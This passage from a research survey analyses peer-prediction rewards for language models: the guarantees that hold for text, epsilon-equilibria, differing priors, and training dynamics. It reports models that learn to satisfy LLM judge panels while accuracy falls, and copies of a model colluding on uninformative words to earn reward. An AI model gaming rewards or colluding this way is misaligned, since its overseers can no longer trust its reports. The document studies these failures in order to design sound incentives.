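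Adding more judges did not solve the problem. A panel of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, which accepted an answer only if all three approved, let through 44 per cent of wrong answers before the training and 65 per cent after it. When Zhou used the panel itself as the reward, the model learned to satisfy all three judges, and a larger judge not used in the training also accepted more wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes the same pattern when the reward was the average verdict of four evaluating models. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising.

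None of these judges used peer prediction, because they rated an answer without comparing it with another. Zhou's remedy comes close, because it requires the judge to write down its own answer before using the one under review. The judge then acts as a peer, and its verdict is simple agreement between the two answers. This requirement reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted to 1.2 per cent, from 72 per cent when it was told to recompute the answer and reject it when unsure.

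Plain agreement works here because only the model is rewarded for it, so the model and the judge can't settle on answering 0 to every question. If the judge answers independently, it accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake, which can't happen more often than it makes mistakes overall. This judge solved about 93 per cent of the problems. In a further test, Zhou had the judge solve each problem without seeing the answer under review and used agreement as the training reward. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. The reward prevented the inflation but barely changed the model's accuracy.

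The remedy depends on a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, the same requirement made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. The remedy also needs answers that can be matched exactly, such as numbers. For a review or an essay, a payer would have to use one of the text scores to compare the judge's answer with the agent's, and training could teach the agent to use wordings that the score overrates.

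## Which guarantees survive the move to text

The theorems about short lists of labels hold for any agent who meets their conditions, whereas experiments can only test particular models. Most of these theorems have counterparts for text, but with conditions that are harder to meet and to check.

| Guarantee | What it takes with a short list | What it takes with text | Status with text |
|---|---|---|---|
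| An agent can't gain by misreporting alone | A known prior or many similar tasks | An accurate language model | Holds up to an epsilon that the payer can't measure |
| Agents needn't share a prior | Many similar tasks | A huge, varied group, or a payer who knows what each agent might believe | Proved, but far from practice |
| No other equilibrium pays more | Subtracting agreement on unrelated tasks | A near-ideal critic, or a predictor that adapts to the agents | Lost with a fixed predictor |
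| Groups can't gain by colluding | Agents who know only their signals | The same | Weaker, and collusion can earn more |
| A few tasks are enough | A very short list | A pretrained language model | Improved |
| Payments aren't too noisy | Payments between −1 and 1 | A yes-or-no critic | Worse with log scores |
| Rewarded answers are true | No known condition | No known condition | Never guaranteed |

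### Honesty up to epsilon

Exact guarantees were already uncommon when agents chose from a short list of labels. The method of Miller and colleagues makes honesty exactly optimal only if the payer knows the prior. Correlated Agreement estimates what it needs from the reports, so agents may still gain up to epsilon by misreporting, but the payer can halve epsilon by collecting four times as many tasks. With a text score, epsilon depends on a language model, and collecting more answers doesn't reduce it.

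The accuracy that the model needs depends on the score. With the log score, as Lu and colleagues proved, forecasts need to be accurate only after honest reports. For scores based on mutual information in general, Xu and colleagues assume that the average score is within ε of the true information for every manipulation an agent might use, and for the honest report too. If S is the score, X the honest report, σ(X) the manipulated one and Y the peer answer, then

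E[S(σ(X), Y)] ≤ I(σ(X); Y) + ε ≤ I(X; Y) + ε ≤ E[S(X, Y)] + 2ε.

The first step holds because the score overrates the manipulated report by at most ε. The second is the data-processing inequality, and the third holds because the score underrates the honest report by at most ε. Manipulation can therefore raise the score by at most 2ε.

For example, suppose an honest review shares 20 nats of information with the peer answer and ε is 5. The honest review might score only 15. A manipulation that destroys 8 nats leaves 12, which might score as high as 17, so the agent could gain 2 nats by making her review worse. Only manipulations that destroy more than 10 nats are sure to lower her score.

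The condition is demanding because ε has to cover the worst manipulation. If a score is accurate to within 1 nat on 999 manipulations and 30 nats too high on the thousandth, ε is 30. Xu and colleagues' worry about unfamiliar texts follows from this. A critic that scores ordinary reviews accurately may make unpredictable errors on a review full of invented jargon or odd formatting, and an agent who searches for high scores will tend to find the errors that favor her. Searching also lets her exploit errors that would otherwise be harmless. If 1,000 drafts contain the same information and the score's errors on them follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat, the highest-scoring draft will score about 3.2 nats too high. Tests with a few fixed manipulations can therefore reveal a large ε but can't rule one out.

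Some scores need less than this. Schoenebeck and Yu proved that a score in the variational form can underestimate the information but never overestimates it on average, so the first ε in the chain disappears and the score has to be accurate only on honest reports. This result applies to the yes-or-no critic. GEM differs from the log score only by an amount the agent can't influence, so the log-score guarantee applies to it when the peer is honest. The 2ε bound therefore matters most for scores that rely on a model's own ratings, such as the ratings of claims from −3 to 3.

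### Agents with different priors

The common prior is the least realistic assumption of the original theory. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a survey, points out that modelling beliefs explicitly adds assumptions and complexity. When answers come from a short list, weaker assumptions are sometimes enough. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) also considers agents without a common prior. For yes-or-no answers, its main condition on their beliefs is only that someone who observes yes becomes more confident that a peer will observe yes, and likewise for no. A reviewer who has written 100 words doesn't expect a peer to write the same 100, so for text the condition would have to concern meanings, and the payer would need a rule for deciding which texts mean the same.

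Qiu and colleagues prove one theorem for a shared prior and another for differing priors. In both, participants receive the same kind of reward as in the experiments. The predictors ("experts" in the paper) also receive log scores for two forecasts of each answer, one made with another participant's answer and one without.

Their first theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same prior, which the payer needn't know. Honest answers and honest forecasts are then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium pays more. The theorem states that this equilibrium pays best for every agent, but the proof covers only the participants. Experts would score higher if all participants gave the same answer, because they could then forecast it perfectly. In the example of the two photograph raters, an expert's two forecasts score −0.69 and −0.50 on average if the raters are honest, and both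 score zero if the raters always say yes.

The second theorem lets priors differ, provided that each participant and each expert draws its prior independently from the same population of priors. It also assumes two limits. I₀ is the largest pointwise mutual information, positive or negative, that any of these priors gives to a pair of answers. L₀ is the largest difference between the log probabilities that two priors give to the same answer. If the number of participants and the number of experts are both at least

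(16(I₀ + L₀)/ε) × ln((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ),

where |A| is the number of possible answers, then with probability 1 − δ honesty is an epsilon-equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than ε by deviating alone. The theorem no longer claims that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium.

The table shows what this requires if δ is 0.05.

| Possible answers | I₀ + L₀ | ε (nats) | Participants, and as many experts |
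|---|---|---|---|
| Four choices | 10 | 1 | 720 |
| Four choices | 10 | 0.1 | 8,300 |
| ASCII texts under 1,024 characters | 10 | 1 | 800,000 |
| ASCII texts under 1,024 characters | 50 | 1 | 4,000,000 |

The requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers, so moving from four choices to more than 10²¹⁵⁵ texts multiplies it by only about 1,100. But the other terms also change. With four choices, a total of 10 for I₀ + L₀ is realistic, because neither can exceed ln(0.97/0.01), or 4.6, if every agent always gives each choice a probability of at least 1 per cent, whether or not it has seen a peer's answer. This bound doesn't carry over to text, since no agent can give every possible text a probability of 1 per cent. GEM put the average information in GPT-4o's reviews at 48 nats with one predictor, and I₀ has to cover the largest value rather than the average. An ε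 of 1 nat is small for a long review but large for a four-choice question, where two answers can share at most ln 4, or 1.39 nats, so the first row guarantees very little.

The required number of participants may also be larger than the theorem states, because the proof has ε² at one point where the theorem has ε. With four choices and an ε of 0.1, using ε² would raise the number from 8,300 to about 112,000.

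Qiu and colleagues' training experiment used four participants and one expert, too few for the theorem's guarantee to apply. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so a small group may still work. The scores identified honest models better as the researchers added participants or experts. The four participants were copies of one model, so they poorly represent a varied population. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their method works better in science and mathematics because models disagree less there, which would make L₀ smaller.

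Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, remove the common prior by giving the payer more knowledge. They study AI agents whose aims and abilities she doesn't know. Each agent reports its *type*, which describes what it can do, what it wants and what it believes about the other agents. The payer doesn't know which type an agent is, but she does know what each type believes. She can therefore turn a reported type into a forecast of the others' reports, as Miller and colleagues do, using that type's own beliefs instead of a shared prior. If *b* is the forecast and *y* is what the others actually report, the agent's score is

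Λ × (2*b*(*y*) − Σ *b*(*y*′)²),

where the sum runs over everything they might report and Λ is a number that the payer chooses. This is the quadratic score, which is strictly proper like the log score. By lying, an agent loses on average Λ times the squared distance between its own forecast and the one that belongs to the false type.

In an example from Bergemann and his coauthors, two agents can each be type H or type L. An H thinks the other agent is H with probability 2/3, and an L is certain that the other is H. If Λ is 1, an H expects a reward of 5/9 for telling the truth and 1/3 for claiming to be L, while an L expects 1 for telling the truth and 7/9 for claiming to be H. Either type therefore expects to lose 2/9 by lying. If an agent would gain something else from a lie, the payer can increase Λ until the loss exceeds that gain. Bergemann and his coauthors assume that the payer can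 increase Λ without limit, since a reward in training is only a number and needn't cost money.

They present this result as a benchmark, and it would be hard to apply to texts. The payer would need to know the beliefs that go with every possible signal, and similar signals lead to similar beliefs. Forecasts of 54 and 55 per cent for a yes-or-no report have a squared distance of only 0.0002. Λ would have to be 5,000 to deter a lie worth 1 unit, and any mistake in the payer's list of beliefs would grow by the same factor. No Λ is large enough if two signals lead to the same belief. Qiu and colleagues don't give the payer such a list, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, but rely on the expert for the forecasts.

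### Equilibria that pay more than honesty

When answers come from a short list, later mechanisms largely fix the original method's tendency to pay more for uninformative answers. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) describes a mechanism that needs no knowledge of the prior. It pays agents strictly more for honesty than for any other equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy, except relabellings, which can pay the same. With enough agents, honesty also pays more than equilibria in which strategies differ, unless those equilibria are close to a relabelling.

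Qiu and colleagues' first theorem has a similar property because its experts adapt. If every participant switches to the same boilerplate, an expert who knows this expects the boilerplate whether or not they see another participant's answer, so the reward disappears. A language model with fixed weights can detect the switch only from its prompt, and the three past questions in Qiu and colleagues' prompts may not reveal a subtler strategy.

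The plain log score has no such correction. Suppose careful reviews average −300 nats, mostly because they are long. If two reviewers both write "Fine", and the predictor gives that answer a probability of 0.001, each scores −6.9. A reviewer can't raise their own score this way alone, because it depends on the length of the peer's review, so honesty can still be an epsilon-equilibrium. GEM removes the incentive to write "Fine" together, since "Fine" can't gain more than 6.9 nats over the forecast without a report, but it still gives long boilerplate too much credit. The yes-or-no critic gives no credit for "Fine" or for boilerplate.

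No equilibrium result protects the payer from a group that deviates together. Qiu and colleagues say that their theorems cover only deception by one participant at a time. They suggest that future work aim for guarantees like those for computer networks that keep working when some machines fail or send false messages.

Schoenebeck and Yu's bound covers joint strategies only if each agent's report depends on nothing except her signal. Agents who read the same task know more than their signals. Two copies of a model could apply the same rule to a paper's title to pick ten words from a list of 10,000. If a GEM predictor gave each word a probability of 1 in 10,000 without the other copy's report and one half with it, each copy would earn 10 × ln 5,000, or about 85 nats, for words that reveal nothing about the paper's quality, unless the rewriting step removed them. Labels limit such schemes,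 because two yes-or-no answers can share at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information.

### Fewer tasks but noisier payments

Text methods need fewer tasks than the older ones. Kong's determinant method requires twice as many tasks as there are labels, which would mean more than 10²¹⁵⁵ tasks if every text under 1,024 characters were a label. Lu and colleagues' method can set payments for reviews of a single paper, because the language model has already learned from other text which statements tend to occur together.

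However, the payer may need many tasks to distinguish the average payment from noise. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment, the two honest raters of photographs earn an average of 0.3 per photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.64. After about 18 photographs, their expected average payment is twice its standard error. When Lu and colleagues deleted half the sentences of conference reviews, the standard deviation of the fall in score was three times the average fall, so the same ratio takes about 36 reviews. Few referees write that many for one conference. The theorems cover only average payments, but a referee who dislikes risk might prefer a smaller fixed fee.

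Bounded payments also limit the damage from rare failures. Schoenebeck and Yu note that if a payer fails to learn a good critic with probability δ and payments can't exceed U, the failure adds at most Uδ to the epsilon in the guarantee. With total variation, a 1 per cent chance of failure adds at most about 0.01. If log scores could range over 300 nats, the same chance could add 3 nats.

### From equilibrium to training

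In an equilibrium, nobody wants to change strategy, but that doesn't explain how agents would get there. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* discusses a laboratory experiment in which people told the truth more often for a fixed payment than for peer prediction payments, even though the payer knew the exact prior. The participants knew the payoffs, but nobody had told them that honesty was an equilibrium.

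Each training update makes a model's higher-scoring answers more likely, without the model reasoning about equilibria. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (Feng, Yu and Chen, 2022) analyses this kind of learning for yes-or-no tasks. In each round, two agents label the same picture and are scored by Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, with the peer's label from the previous round as the unrelated answer. Each round, an agent can be honest, swap the labels, always say yes or always say no.

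Economists often assume that a learner has *no regret*, meaning that in the long run she earns on average at least as much as her best single option would have earned. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that under any payment that depends on a fixed number of recent rounds, two agents can have no regret and still never settle on honest reporting. In the proof, the agents agree on a sequence of labels beforehand and ignore the pictures.

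A narrower class of learners does converge. They choose based on what each option would have earned so far, and they almost always pick an option that is far ahead. An example is *multiplicative weights*, which picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its running total. Always saying yes gains 1 when the peer switches from no to yes and loses 1 when the peer switches back, so its total stays between −1 and 1. Honesty and swapping have opposite totals, because exactly one of them matches any label the peer gives.

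If both agents are honest and their signals agree as often as those of the two raters, honesty gains about 0.3 a round, or about 9 over 30 rounds. By then, an agent who uses multiplicative weights will choose another option less than once in 2,500 rounds. If one agent is honest while the other swaps, both lose 0.3 a round and eventually change strategy. Feng, Yu and Chen prove that the agents will end up either both honest or both swapping, but can't predict which.

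The 2022 version of this proof had a gap. A correction adds the condition that the chance of choosing another option must fall fast enough as the leading option's advantage grows, as it does with multiplicative weights. The paper's simulations don't test the theorem, because their signals violate its assumptions and their measure of convergence includes cases where agents settle on the same uninformative label.

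A language model in training has an enormous number of possible answers and learns the scores only of those it samples, whereas the agents in the theorem have four options and learn what each one would have earned. Feng, Yu and Chen leave open whether any mechanism ensures convergence with even three labels. Their proof also relies on uninformative labels earning nothing. If a fixed predictor scores boilerplate too highly, the same reinforcement could teach the model to write boilerplate instead.

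An equilibrium guarantees only that if a model and its peers are already honest and the predictor is perfect, no change to the model's answers would raise its expected reward. Training would then not reward the model for moving away from honesty. An epsilon-equilibrium is weaker, especially under optimisation, because it allows changes that raise expected reward by up to epsilon. A person might not look for a wording that adds 0.03 nats to her score, but training will reinforce that wording if it does slightly better over thousands of answers. The model could move far from honest reporting while its total gain stayed below epsilon.

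Developers often train a model against copies of itself, and if the copies share weights, every update changes all of them. The equilibrium condition only ensures that no agent gains by deviating alone, so it doesn't cover all the copies changing together. Honesty would need to earn the highest reward of any strategy the whole group could adopt, which a fixed log-score predictor doesn't guarantee.

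### Honest answers and true answers

All of these guarantees concern how an agent's report relates to her signal, not whether the signal is accurate. Suppose both raters of photographs mistake red paint for blood, and red paint appears in half of the violent pictures and half of the harmless ones. Their signals could still match on 80 per cent of the pictures, as before. They would still earn 0.3 a picture, or 0.19 nats under payment by mutual information, although only half their verdicts would be right. A payer who sees only the reports can't distinguish these raters from accurate ones, so no payment formula can favour accuracy.

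With text too, every version rewards a sincere mistake that the agents share. The scoring language model encodes some knowledge of the world, but under the log score this knowledge helps an agent only if it improves the forecast of her peer's answer. If that knowledge includes the fact that a mistake is common, the model will predict that the peer makes it too.

Asking agents to predict each other's answers can sometimes expose a shared mistake. Lu and colleagues mention the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say "yes" because Philadelphia is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. A method that Prelec and colleagues published in 2017 asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will say, then picks the answer that is more popular than predicted. Suppose 65 per cent say "yes" and expect 80 per cent to agree,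 while the 35 per cent who know better expect 70 per cent to say "yes". The average prediction for "no" is then 23.5 per cent, but the actual share is 35 per cent, so the method picks "no". The method depends on a short list of answers and a minority who know both the truth and the common mistake, and there is no such minority if all the models learned the same mistake in training.
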